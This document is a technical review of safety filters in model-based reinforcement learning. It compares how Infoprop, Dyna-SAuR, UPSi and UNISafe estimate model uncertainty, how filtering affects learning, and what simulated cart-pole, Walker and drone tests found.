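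But networks can also agree because they share a fault. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls one such fault *model inadequacy*, where the model's structure cannot represent the dynamics, so even the best-fitting parameters give wrong predictions. More data does not help, because it makes the networks converge more closely on the same wrong answer. The remedy is a more expressive model, which is not always practical.

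Suppose the car's brakes deliver 5 m/s² when cold and 4 m/s² when hot, but the state contains only speed and distance. If 60% of the records come from cold brakes, all five networks will predict about 4.6 m/s², and more data will bring their predictions closer together. They will also predict some noise, since the records vary. But the model draws this noise independently at each step, so over a stop of about 43 steps it largely averages out, and the average deceleration nearly always lies between 4.4 and 4.8 m/s². Hot brakes stay hot for the whole stop, so from 10 m/s the car needs 12.5 m to stop with hot brakes, while the model predicts about 10.9 m.

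The records can also be wrong. Each network trains on a random resample containing about 63% of the distinct records, so a miscalibrated speedometer affects every network in the same way.

Infoprop, the source of the uncertainty measures in Dyna-SAuR and UPSi, therefore relies on two assumptions about the certain set. The first is that no network underestimates the environment's noise, and the second is that the ensemble's predictions are right on average. According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, engineers can enforce the first by initialising the networks' variances suitably, and the second typically holds if the networks have enough capacity. With hot brakes, the second assumption fails however large the networks are, because their input lacks the information they need.

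### Separating noise from model error

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop to fix a flaw in the usual way of producing rollouts. At each step, the usual method picks one network at random and draws the next state from its prediction, so disagreement between the networks is treated as extra randomness in the environment. If the noise has a variance of 0.01 and the networks' means also have a variance of 0.01, the imagined states have twice the variance they should, and the excess builds up from step to step. In a one-dimensional random walk, such rollouts soon spread much more widely than the real process.

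Infoprop first estimates the two sources of variation separately. For a single state variable, if network $e$ of $E$ predicts the mean $f_e$ and the noise variance $\Sigma_e$, the estimates are

$$\bar\Sigma=\Bigl(\frac1E\sum_{e}\frac1{\Sigma_e}\Bigr)^{-1},\qquad \bar f=\bar\Sigma\,\frac1E\sum_{e}\frac{f_e}{\Sigma_e},\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1E\sum_{e}(f_e-\bar f)^2$$

Here $\bar\Sigma$ is the noise variance, $\bar f$ the combined mean and $\hat\Sigma$ the model variance, which measures disagreement. Infoprop then draws a state $\hat s$ in the usual way and asks which real outcome it most likely corresponds to. This is the calculation that engineers use to recover a signal from a noisy measurement:

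$$\tilde s=\bar f+G\,(\hat s-\bar f)+\sqrt{(1-G)\,\bar\Sigma}\;u,\qquad G=\frac{\bar\Sigma}{\bar\Sigma+\hat\Sigma}$$

where $u$ is a standard normal random number. The factor $G$ is the share of the total variance that comes from noise.

Suppose the combined mean for the car's next speed is 9.75 m/s and the drawn value is 9.95 m/s, with a noise variance of 0.01. If the model variance is 0.001, $G$ is 0.91, and Infoprop moves the value only slightly, to 9.93 m/s, leaving a standard deviation of 0.03 m/s. If the model variance is 0.01, $G$ is 0.5. Half of the deviation probably comes from model error, so Infoprop moves the value to 9.85 m/s, leaving a standard deviation of 0.07 m/s.

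Across many draws, the correction removes exactly the excess spread. The drawn values have variance $\bar\Sigma+\hat\Sigma$, so the variance of the Infoprop states is

$$G^2(\bar\Sigma+\hat\Sigma)+(1-G)\,\bar\Sigma=G\,\bar\Sigma+(1-G)\,\bar\Sigma=\bar\Sigma$$

This is the estimated noise variance alone. Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop on Hopper with a model trained on 120,000 real steps. For the state variable they plot, Infoprop's rollouts stayed much closer to the real distribution over 20 steps than ordinary rollouts did. With its stopping rules, Infoprop gave consistent rollouts of up to 100 steps, while MBPO's rollouts spread widely after 11 steps.

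### Two limits on a rollout

The remaining variance, $(1-G)\bar\Sigma$, also indicates how far to trust a step. Infoprop converts it into an *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The sum of these entropies along a rollout is the information about the real trajectory lost by using the model.

Infoprop limits the entropy of each step and the total over a rollout. In the version that Frauenknecht and colleagues tested, the limit per step is the 99th percentile of the entropies that the model produces on recorded transitions. The limit on the total is 100 times the 1st percentile, which represents an exceptionally precise prediction. If the 1st percentile is 0.02 bits, the total limit is 2 bits, and a rollout with 0.1 bits per step would reach it after 20 steps. Every state variable has its own two limits, and the rollout ends as soon as any variable exceeds either one.

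These rules need little tuning, but they only compare one uncertainty with another and don't check either against the model's error. If the networks disagree even about the recorded transitions, the limit per step rises with the disagreement, so about 99% of the records still pass for each variable, however poorly the model fits them.

When Dyna-SAuR trains its filter, a rollout counts as a failure only if the uncertainty of a single step exceeds its limit. If the summed uncertainty gets too high, the rollout ends without a penalty. Penalizing the sum would make little sense because it grows even in a perfectly safe rollout, so the filter would appear to fail whatever it did. When the rollout ends, the critic's estimate of future returns replaces the missing steps. A danger beyond that point affects training only if other rollouts start closer to it.

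### UPSi's ratio

UPSi uses the average of $G$ over the state variables as its certainty score, and adds a state-action pair to the certain set if the score reaches a threshold. With a noise variance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, a model variance of 0.001 gives a score of 0.91, which passes, while a model variance of 0.01 gives 0.5, which fails.

The score always lies between 0 and 1, which makes the threshold easy to set. But a ratio can rank situations differently from the remaining variance that Infoprop uses, as these invented values for the car's next speed show:

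| Surface | Noise variance | Model variance | Remaining variance (Infoprop) | Ratio (UPSi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar gravel | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.0036 | 0.91 |
| Familiar, very even asphalt | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| Ice, where each network predicts little noise | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

On the asphalt, the networks' predictions differ by about 1 cm/s, which hardly matters. UPSi still rejects the asphalt because the noise is just as small, while Infoprop accepts it. On the ice, the predictions differ by about 1 m/s. UPSi rejects the ice, but Infoprop rates it as more certain than the gravel, because the remaining variance can never exceed the estimated noise variance. Infoprop measures how well the model can reconstruct the outcome of the noise, and there is almost nothing to reconstruct where the networks predict almost no noise. Dyna-SAuR's certain set therefore reliably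 excludes ice only if the networks also predict enough noise there.

A single overconfident network can cause this problem. If four networks predict a noise variance of 0.04 and the fifth predicts 0.0001, the combined noise variance falls to about 0.0005, and the fifth network determines 99% of the combined mean. The assumption that no network underestimates the noise rules this case out, but only inside the certain set. Infoprop uses the same variance estimates to decide what belongs to that set, so the assumption helps only if the estimates are already sound.

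UPSi's average can be high even when the model is useless for one state variable. The drone in UPSi's tests has 12 state variables. If $G$ is 1 for eleven of them and 0 for the twelfth, the average is 0.92, which passes a threshold of 0.9. If the twelfth variable is the drone's height, the filter could approve a plan that crashes the drone. Infoprop avoids this by checking each variable separately.

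Infoprop's tests cast some doubt on UPSi's assumption that the certain set never shrinks as data accumulate. On Ant, the average rollout became shorter during training, which Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute to the model overfitting its early data and then generalising poorly. Rollouts also become shorter if the policy moves into less familiar states, so the certain set may not have shrunk, but the result shows that more data do not always make a model usable for longer rollouts.

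### A check on the cart-pole

Eisele and colleagues state that safety in the model carries over to the real environment only as far as the model is accurate throughout the certain set. In their revised paper, they tested this on the cart-pole by comparing the predictions of the models from the first five iterations of one training run with the simulator that serves as the real environment.

The cart-pole's state has four variables: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Eisele and colleagues examined two slices of the state space, each on a grid of 81 × 81 states. In one slice they varied the cart's position and velocity while the pole stood upright at rest. In the other they varied the pole's angle and angular velocity while the cart stood still at the centre. The grids extended to the failure limits for position and angle, and to nearly the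 highest velocities seen in training. They tried the same 32 random actions in every state, giving about 420,000 state-action pairs per model.

Every pair inside the certain set had a one-step error below 0.01, measured as the distance between the predicted mean and the true next state. The model was accurate over a considerably larger region than the certain set, so the limit was conservative. The certain set also grew as data accumulated. The overconfident agreement described above did not occur, at least on these slices.

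The test leaves out many of the states that matter most for the task. The agent has to drive the cart quickly to a position of 4.1 on a track that ends at 4.8, and brake there without letting the pole tip too far. During this manoeuvre, the cart moves away from the centre while the pole leans and swings, so all four variables differ from zero, whereas at least two of them are zero in both slices.

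The test also covers only single steps, whereas the filter trains on long rollouts. If every step shifted the predicted position by 0.01 in the same direction, the error after 70 steps would equal the distance between the goal and the end of the track. Real errors may be smaller and partly cancel out, but a one-step test cannot show whether they do.

The check does not cover Walker, which is a harder case. Neural networks tend to smooth abrupt changes such as the robot's footfalls. If all seven networks smooth them in a similar way, they could agree on a wrong prediction at the moment that determines whether the robot stumbles. Dyna-SAuR's low number of failures on Walker suggests that such errors are uncommon or not serious, but this evidence is indirect, because the filter may also prevent failures by keeping the robot well away from the limits.

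The Mini Wheelbot provides similar indirect evidence from real hardware. In the position paper that describes it, Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that an ensemble restricted to its certain set can replace a hand-built simulator. The noise it predicts also replaces the random variations that engineers normally add to simulators so that a policy copes with the real machine. The policy raced well, so the model must have been accurate enough along the routes the policy took, but the result doesn't show whether ensemble disagreement would have revealed errors elsewhere. The paper leaves models that work from camera images to future research.

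### Setting the threshold from held-out data

Seo and colleagues built UNISafe for camera images and used a statistical method to choose the threshold. Its ensemble of networks predicts the next state of the compressed scene. The uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This difference is zero if all the networks predict the same distribution, however noisy.

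The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that uses held-out examples to turn a score into a decision with a known error rate. Suppose 99 recorded trajectories are set aside from training, and the designer accepts a rate of 5% at both stages of the calculation:

1. For each trajectory, find the uncertainty that 95% of its steps do not exceed.
2. Sort the 99 resulting values.
3. Use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

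If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, there is at least a 95% probability that at least 95% of its steps will stay within the threshold. Infoprop's percentiles don't have this guarantee because they come from the data the networks were trained on.

The guarantee limits false alarms, in which the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, but not how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses. Even an infinitely high threshold would satisfy the guarantee, because every familiar step would pass. Seo and colleagues say that the guarantee covers only data like those in the records, and that it applies to detecting unfamiliar transitions rather than to the safety of the whole system.

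Experiments therefore have to test whether the threshold identifies states that are actually unsafe. In one test, a simulated car learned from 1,000 trajectories that never entered the forbidden areas at the sides. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter detected only 43% of the unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter detected 96% of the unsafe states but correctly classified only 85% of the safe ones. Calibration chose a good threshold in this test, but a moderately higher one would have made the filter unreliable.

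A harder test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each filter corrected the same policy from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a simpler uncertainty measure | 18% | 54% | 28% |

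The simpler measure is the variance of the networks' mean predictions. Seo and colleagues argue that it does not properly separate noise from missing data, which makes the filter too cautious. Using the simpler measure led to slightly fewer failures, but the robot often did not finish. In this test, UNISafe's measure therefore mainly gave the robot more freedom at a similar level of safety. Even so, one attempt in five failed, which is far too many for a machine that must not break anything.

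UNISafe was also tested on a real robot arm playing Jenga, trained on 720 recorded trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. In replays of 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, UNISafe prevented more collapses than a filter that considered only known failures.

### When disagreement fades and errors grow

The most direct evidence that ensembles can be overconfident comes from models of this kind. Berger and colleagues studied the world model behind Dreamer, a widely used agent that learns from images. They trained it on four simulated control tasks, five times each, and added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next compressed state. They then used the model to predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting points, ran the same actions in the simulator, and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones.

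From unfamiliar starting points, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the position error kept growing. From familiar starting points, the error also grew, but disagreement stayed low throughout. The model's predicted rewards were systematically too high.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an *attractor*, a region towards which imagined trajectories drift. If an imagined car slides onto ice, the model may return it to dry asphalt within a few steps, because most of the training data come from there. The networks' predictions then agree again, since they are all accurate on asphalt, but a real car would still be on the ice. In several tasks the familiar regions also seem to have high rewards, which would explain the optimism.

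Berger and colleagues list UNISafe among the methods that rely on the assumption they question. UNISafe is partly protected because it scores each transition, not just the resulting state, and treats the first breach of the threshold as a failure. An imagined car that slides onto the ice has therefore failed before the model predicts its return to the asphalt. UNISafe's car test supports scoring transitions. A detector that judged only how familiar the imagined state looked recognised 56% of the unsafe states, while one that also considered the action recognised 87%.

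This defence does not cover rollouts that begin in familiar regions and gradually become inaccurate, since no single step looks suspicious. A limit on accumulated uncertainty, like Infoprop's, would eventually end them. But if disagreement is equally low in accurate and inaccurate rollouts, such a limit acts like a fixed maximum length. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong in familiar regions, and that their ensemble may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty because it is a separate component.

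The comparison is more favourable for Dyna-SAuR and UPSi, which predict physical quantities such as positions and speeds. When Berger and colleagues ran an Infoprop model of HalfCheetah from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and the networks' disagreement stayed high, so a threshold would have caught the problem. They describe this part of their analysis as qualitative, and it rests on a few selected rollouts. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states by looking for high disagreement, so the experiment could not find states in which the networks were wrong but agreed from the outset, as with the hot brakes.

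A better measure of disagreement may not be enough to solve the problem for images. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these models compress a scene, and that the models have to change.

The data filter of Li and colleagues uses distance from recorded data instead of disagreement between networks. It discards an imagined transition if its state and action are too far from every recorded pair, and allows larger distances as the model improves. With this filter, MBPO needed fewer real steps on simulated robots than the original MBPO, even when a single network replaced the ensemble. Distance shows where data is missing even if several networks agree there. It does not flag the hot brakes, though, because many recorded pairs lie nearby. The filter also removes individual transitions without ending the rollout, so if an imagined car slid onto the ice and jumped back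 to the asphalt, the steps after the jump would remain in the training data.

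## What filtering does to learning and exploration

A safety filter changes what the agent learns from. Suppose the car is 10.3 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the control policy proposes coasting. The filter makes the car brake at about 2 m/s² instead, so the agent observes the result of an action it did not choose. The designer has to decide whether the learning algorithm should associate that result with coasting or with braking. The filter also keeps the agent away from places where the model lacks data, although data from there would improve the model most.

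### Part of the environment or part of the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to include a filter in training. The first treats the filter as part of the environment. The algorithm submits an action and receives a new state and a reward, without any information about the filter's correction, so any standard algorithm works unchanged. The second makes the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then scores only safe actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the filter to calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

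Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment, because the same policy and filter produce the same behaviour in both cases. The individual updates are also identical for some algorithms, such as A2C, which has a stochastic policy and a critic that scores states instead of actions. The updates differ for algorithms such as TD3, which has a deterministic policy and a critic that scores actions. Dyna-SAuR trains its control policy with a variant of TD3 and treats the filter as part of the environment.

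The difference comes from what Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing*, where the filter turns many proposals into the same action. In the example, the filter permits only actions from −1 (full braking) to −0.4. Proposals of 0, 0.5 and 1 all become −0.4 and lead to the same next state and reward. If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives all three the same value. TD3 improves its policy by following the slope of the critic. Here the slope is zero, so when the policy proposes full acceleration, the critic provides no indication that braking at −0.6 might be better.

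If the filter is part of the policy, the critic has a useful slope, but the filter blocks it. With $a$ as the proposed action and $a^{\mathrm V}$ as the executed one, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dQ}{da}=\frac{dQ}{da^{\mathrm V}}\cdot\frac{da^{\mathrm V}}{da}$$

and the last factor is zero for every forbidden proposal, since a small change in the proposal leaves the executed action at −0.4. With several motors, only part of the information disappears. Take the robot with two motors and the boundary direction $w=(0.6, 0.8)$. If the filter corrects a proposal, a further change along the boundary, in the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, passes through in full, while a change along $w$ has no effect. The policy can learn to move along the boundary but not to cross it.

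Aliasing harms learning more when the filter is treated as part of the policy, because the chain rule then multiplies the gradient by a filter derivative that is exactly zero along the aliased directions. When the filter is treated as part of the environment, the gradient comes from a learned critic that is only approximately flat in those directions, and the critic's errors can leave enough slope for the policy to improve.

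### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to reduce the reward whenever the filter has to intervene:

$$\tilde r=r-\kappa\,\lVert a-a^{\mathrm V}\rVert^2$$

With a weight $\kappa$ of 1, proposing 0 in the example costs 0.16 and proposing 1 costs 1.96, so the critic slopes towards the permitted actions again. If the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't restore the blocked slope. Designers can instead add the squared distance to the policy's training loss. This moves proposals to the boundary of the permitted set but no further, because the distance is zero there. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties for the unfiltered proposals. This critic can also move proposals into the set's interior if that avoids later corrections.

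They tested these variants with TD3 on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives mean returns; values closer to zero are better. The last two columns give the return at the best weight they tried, from 0.1 to 2, and the last column also uses the better of the two remedies.

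| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | In environment, with penalty | In policy, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better on three tasks than treating it as part of the policy, and several runs of the policy version did not converge. With a remedy, the policy version matched or beat the environment version on every task, but training took roughly 4 to 12 times as long. Returns varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences in the table are not reliable.

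A penalty can also reduce the return. On the building task, a weight of 1 eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. An agent can avoid corrections by staying far from the boundary, even when the best actions lie close to it.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied penalties with a predictive safety filter on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight in 5 seconds, but its permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would have broken a constraint. They trained PPO with three changes: the filter corrected every training action, the reward included the squared penalty, and episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan.

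Standard training broke a constraint in 83% of its steps, compared with 0.2% for training with all three changes. The remaining violations occurred because the filter could exceed its limits, with a penalty, when it found no valid plan. Filtering accounted for most of the reduction, while the safe starting states mainly sped up learning. With all three changes, the agent passed a return of 200, out of a possible 250, in 40% as many steps as standard training, but each step took about five times as long to compute.

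The weight of the penalty affected how the drone flew and how much it depended on the filter:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Change in motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

The last column measures *chattering*, in which the policy repeatedly chooses actions that would break a constraint and the filter repeatedly corrects them. Stronger penalties made the flight smoother. With weak penalties, the agent relied on the filter to steer, and its return fell sharply when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. With a penalty weight of 10 or more, switching off the filter hardly changed the return, but the drone still broke constraints, so a penalty does not replace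 the filter.

Filtering increased return only modestly. Standard training with a penalty for breaking constraints reached a return of 210, 2% below the best filtered agent. Results were similar in flights with a real Crazyflie, where the best filtered agent scored 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for standard training with such a penalty and 264 without one. These policies had trained in simulation, so the flights do not test safety during training on hardware. The filter also had a model of the drone and an estimate of the model's largest error, neither of which is available to Dyna-SAuR.

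Eisele and colleagues use the plain distance as the penalty instead of its square:

$$\tilde r=r-\lVert a-a^{\mathrm V}\rVert_2$$

With a weight of 1, a correction of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.1, compared with 0.01 if the penalty were squared, so the agent has a stronger incentive to avoid small corrections. This penalty keeps the same slope all the way to the boundary, while a squared penalty becomes almost flat near it. Eisele and colleagues use the same weight for the cart-pole and Walker, although the right balance depends on the size of the task reward.

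### Which action to store

The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists four ways to record a corrected step for the agent. The first three keep one record, which contains the proposed action without a penalty, the proposed action with a penalty, or the executed action with the ordinary reward. The fourth keeps two records, one with the proposed action and a penalty and one with the executed action.

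Dyna-SAuR also keeps two records of each real step, but for different purposes:

- The control policy learns from $(s,\ a,\ s',\ r-\lVert a-a^{\mathrm V}\rVert_2)$, which contains the proposed action and the reduced reward.
- The dynamics model learns from $(s,\ a^{\mathrm V},\ s',\ r)$, which contains the executed action and the original reward.

Suppose the control policy proposes full acceleration, 1, and the filter replaces it with −0.4. The car slows from 10 to 9.9 m/s. The control policy's record pairs the proposed 1 with this slowdown and a penalty of 1.4. The model's record pairs the slowdown with −0.4, the braking actually applied.

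If the model stored the proposed action, it would learn that full acceleration near a wall slows the car down. All seven networks would train on the same false records, so they would tend to agree, and the certain set could include that action. A filter trained in this model would then learn to permit full acceleration near the wall, which would add 0.25 m/s to the real car's speed at every step.

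If the control policy stored the executed action with the reduced reward, the 1.4 penalty would lower the estimated value of braking, even though the proposal to accelerate caused it. The critic would also have no records of forbidden actions and would have to estimate their values without data. Because Dyna-SAuR's critic evaluates unfiltered proposals, an estimate that is too high would lead the policy to propose the forbidden action, and no later record would correct the estimate.

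Storing the executed action can work with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that these algorithms may treat the filter as an expert and store its action. The critic then has to score filtered actions throughout, as it does when the filter is part of the policy. On-policy algorithms such as PPO have to store the proposed action, because their updates depend on how likely the policy was to choose the stored action.

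Records of executed actions also stay useful for longer than records of proposed actions. The result of an executed action depends only on the environment, so the model can use old records indefinitely. The result of a proposed action also depends on the filter. Dyna-SAuR trains a new filter in every round, so it discards the control policy's records at the start of each round and keeps the model's.

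### When filtering costs no performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not reduce the return the agent can eventually reach. They consider tasks in which the probability of failure must be exactly zero. In each state from which the agent can stay safe forever, $\mathbb A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the actions that keep it in such states. A filter $\phi$ is *perfect* if it meets two conditions:

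1. Whatever the agent proposes, the filter outputs an action in $\mathbb A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.
2. If the proposal is already in $\mathbb A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, the filter leaves it unchanged.

If the filter is perfect and every episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe, the agent never fails during training. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one, provided its usual requirements still hold, such as trying actions often enough. If the trained policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

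The proof compares the best value of a state with and without the filter. For any estimate $V$ of future returns,

$$\sup_{a\in\mathbb A}\Bigl\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\Bigr\}=\sup_{a\in\mathbb A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]\Bigr\}$$

On the left side of the equation, the agent may propose any action and the filter corrects it, while on the right, the agent chooses directly among the safe actions. The two sides are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions and lets every safe action through. Repeating this calculation gives the same optimal values in both cases.

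The theorem holds without a correction penalty, and adding one does not change the best return. The agent can behave the same way and avoid the penalty by proposing the action the filter would have chosen. The losses that Markgraf and colleagues measured must therefore come from imperfect learning. For example, an agent that adds noise to its actions will trigger corrections whenever it is near the boundary, so it may learn to stay away from it.

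Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle without hitting anything. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback policy, and checked whether the car could come to a stop. It allowed no failures during training in five runs per task, and returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered training. A second filter, which used a learned estimate of safety, allowed some failures, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Both filters used a fallback policy trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, while the control policies needed only 100,000 to 150,000. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent can obtain such a filter from limited data.

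A filter learned from limited data generally cannot be perfect. Suppose the records show only that the car's brakes can slow it at somewhere between 4 and 6 m/s². At 10 m/s and 12.6 m from the wall, coasting for one more step is safe with the stronger brakes but makes a crash unavoidable with the weaker ones. Without more data about the brakes, the filter may violate the first condition if it permits coasting there, or the second if it doesn't.

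Dyna-SAuR by design does not meet the second condition, because its filter blocks safe actions that are unfamiliar. Its half-spaces can also exclude other safe actions. The first condition cannot be met either, because unbounded noise keeps the failure probability above zero and a trained network can make mistakes.

A weaker result holds if we replace $\mathbb A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ in the proof with the actions the filter permits. The same argument then shows that the agent can reach the best return available within the filter's limits, but it does not guarantee safety. The return lost to the filter then depends on how far those limits expand as the agent collects data.

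### How the certain set can grow

Dyna-SAuR counts leaving the certain set as a failure when it trains the filter, but the set can grow only if the agent collects informative data. Some of this data comes from just beyond the data already recorded, where the networks still agree and the task reward can lead the control policy. Corrections also produce data at the edge, because the filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, which lies exactly on the filter's boundary. The penalty on corrections makes such data rarer.

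The set of allowed actions is not guaranteed to grow, because Dyna-SAuR recalculates the uncertainty threshold after each round as a percentile of the model's uncertainty about its records. If that uncertainty falls for most records, the threshold falls too, and an action whose uncertainty has not changed can drop out of the set. By contrast, UPSi's terminal set only gains states, as long as its assumptions hold.

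On the cart-pole, the set expanded far enough for the agent to reach a goal well outside the initial data. On Walker, the set also grew substantially, but less than on the cart-pole, and the agent's performance stagnated. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method is limited in how efficiently it can expand the set in many dimensions. Even so, the agent learned a walking gait on Walker that was absent from the initial data.

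Part of the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions. A state-action pair has 5 variables for the cart-pole and 23 for Walker. Extending a region by 10% along every variable increases its volume by a factor of 1.6 in 5 dimensions and by a factor of 9 in 23. The agent does not have to cover all of this space, but its model can be wrong in many more directions.

The amount of new data relative to the initial dataset also matters. The first round's 40,000 real steps more than double the cart-pole's dataset but add only 1% to Walker's.

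The half-space filter probably makes this harder, because it needs a model that is accurate over a whole half-space of actions in each new state. The initial data contain many random actions, but later data come from the control policy with only a little noise. Walker therefore tries a narrow range of motor commands in each new posture, and the model may remain uncertain about the rest.

Eisele and colleagues suggest *active exploration* as future work, in which the agent deliberately seeks informative data. ActSafe already does this by using uncertainty as its reward in the first part of training. In Dyna-SAuR, a simple version could add a bonus to the control policy's reward:

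$$\tilde r=r+\eta\,H(s,a)-\lVert a-a^{\mathrm V}\rVert_2$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the model's remaining uncertainty about the next state and $\eta$ sets the value of information. The bonus would be largest just inside the certain set, while the filter would still try to keep the agent from leaving it. A car whose task never requires more than 5 m/s would then have a reason to try 5.5 m/s on an empty road. It would also have a reason to brake with different strengths at that speed, which is the kind of variety that Walker's later data lack.

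Such a bonus would take real steps away from the task, and in 23 dimensions the agent could spend most of them on movements it will never need. The bonus would also send the machine more often to the edge of the certain set, where an overconfident model or a gap in the filter is most likely to cause a failure.

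## What the tests in simulation found

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated machines, and Frauenknecht and colleagues tested UPSi on three. Each method had fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with. Neither group tested the other's method, so the results do not show which is safer.

### Dyna-SAuR's two tasks

The simpler machine is a cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top. It has four state variables and one action, a push to the left or right. A run fails if the cart moves more than 4.8 from the centre of the track or the pole tilts more than 0.42 radians (24°). The standard task only requires the pole to stay upright. Eisele and colleagues added a goal at 4.1, so the cart has to travel quickly towards the end of the track and stop within the last 0.7.

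Stopping a cart-pole takes more foresight than stopping a car, because the pole falls forwards if the cart simply slows down. The cart first has to speed up briefly so that the pole leans backwards. With a steady lean at the 24° limit, the cart can brake at about $9.8\times\tan 24^\circ\approx4.4$ m/s². If the distances are in metres, it can then stop within 0.7 m only if it passes the goal at less than about 2.5 m/s. At a much higher speed, the state is no longer viable, even though the cart is still on the track and the pole is still upright.

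The other machine is Walker, the two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors. A marked point on its body must stay between 0.8 and 1.2 above the ground, and its torso must stay within 0.9 radians (52°) of upright. The reward is the same as in the standard task. The upper height limit rules out high jumps, which lowers the best return the robot can reach.

That limit makes some failures unavoidable well before they happen, because the robot has nothing to push against in the air. Suppose the marked point is at 1.1 m and rising at 2 m/s when the feet leave the ground. If the body keeps its shape, the point will rise another 20 cm, crossing the 1.2 m limit after about 0.06 seconds. To stay below the limit, the point must be rising at no more than 1.4 m/s at takeoff. The filter therefore has to restrict the push-off, while the robot is still well inside its limits.

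### Failures and returns

Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with PPO-Lagrangian, DH-RL and Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based learner that uses Infoprop's rollouts but has no protection against failures. They ran each algorithm with 10 seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices).

On both the cart-pole and Walker, Dyna-SAuR had at most a hundredth as many failures as any other method, and none of its cart-pole runs had more than one. These counts include the new control policy's clumsy first attempts in every round. Among the three safety methods, Dyna-SAuR earned the highest return on the cart-pole and matched PPO-Lagrangian on Walker, where its return stagnated. Infoprop-Dyna earned a higher return than all three on both machines.

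Infoprop-Dyna received the same initial data as Dyna-SAuR and uses the same kind of model, so comparing the two mainly shows the effect of the filter. DH-RL has a filter but no model, so comparing it with Dyna-SAuR mainly shows the benefit of training the filter in a model. The tests did not include a competitor that combines a learned model with another form of safety, such as SMBPO's penalty or ActSafe's pessimistic budget. SMBPO also had only a fraction of the failures of model-free methods, so part of the hundredfold reduction might be possible without a filter.

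Some of the gap in return between Infoprop-Dyna and Dyna-SAuR might remain even if both learners ran without a safety filter, because they also differ in how they train and in network size. Infoprop-Dyna improves one policy throughout training, while Dyna-SAuR starts a new one every 40,000 real steps. Infoprop-Dyna's policy and critic also have 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, compared with 256 in Dyna-SAuR.

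Eisele and colleagues also plotted which pushes the final cart-pole filter allows, and the pattern is what one would expect from the physics. When the pole is close to upright and the speeds are low, the filter allows pushes in both directions. As the tilt and the speeds increase, the allowed range shrinks until it includes only pushes to one side.

### Which parts of Dyna-SAuR matter

Eisele and colleagues removed three parts of the method, one at a time:

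- **The mapping from a vector to a half-space.** This mattered most. On Walker, the variant that learned $w$ and $b$ directly had the most failures and the lowest return.
- **The penalty on long vectors.** Without it, the cart-pole filter was still safe but too restrictive, and the return fell. On Walker, the return fell and failures increased.
- **The special starting states for rollouts.** Without them, failures increased and returns fell on both machines.

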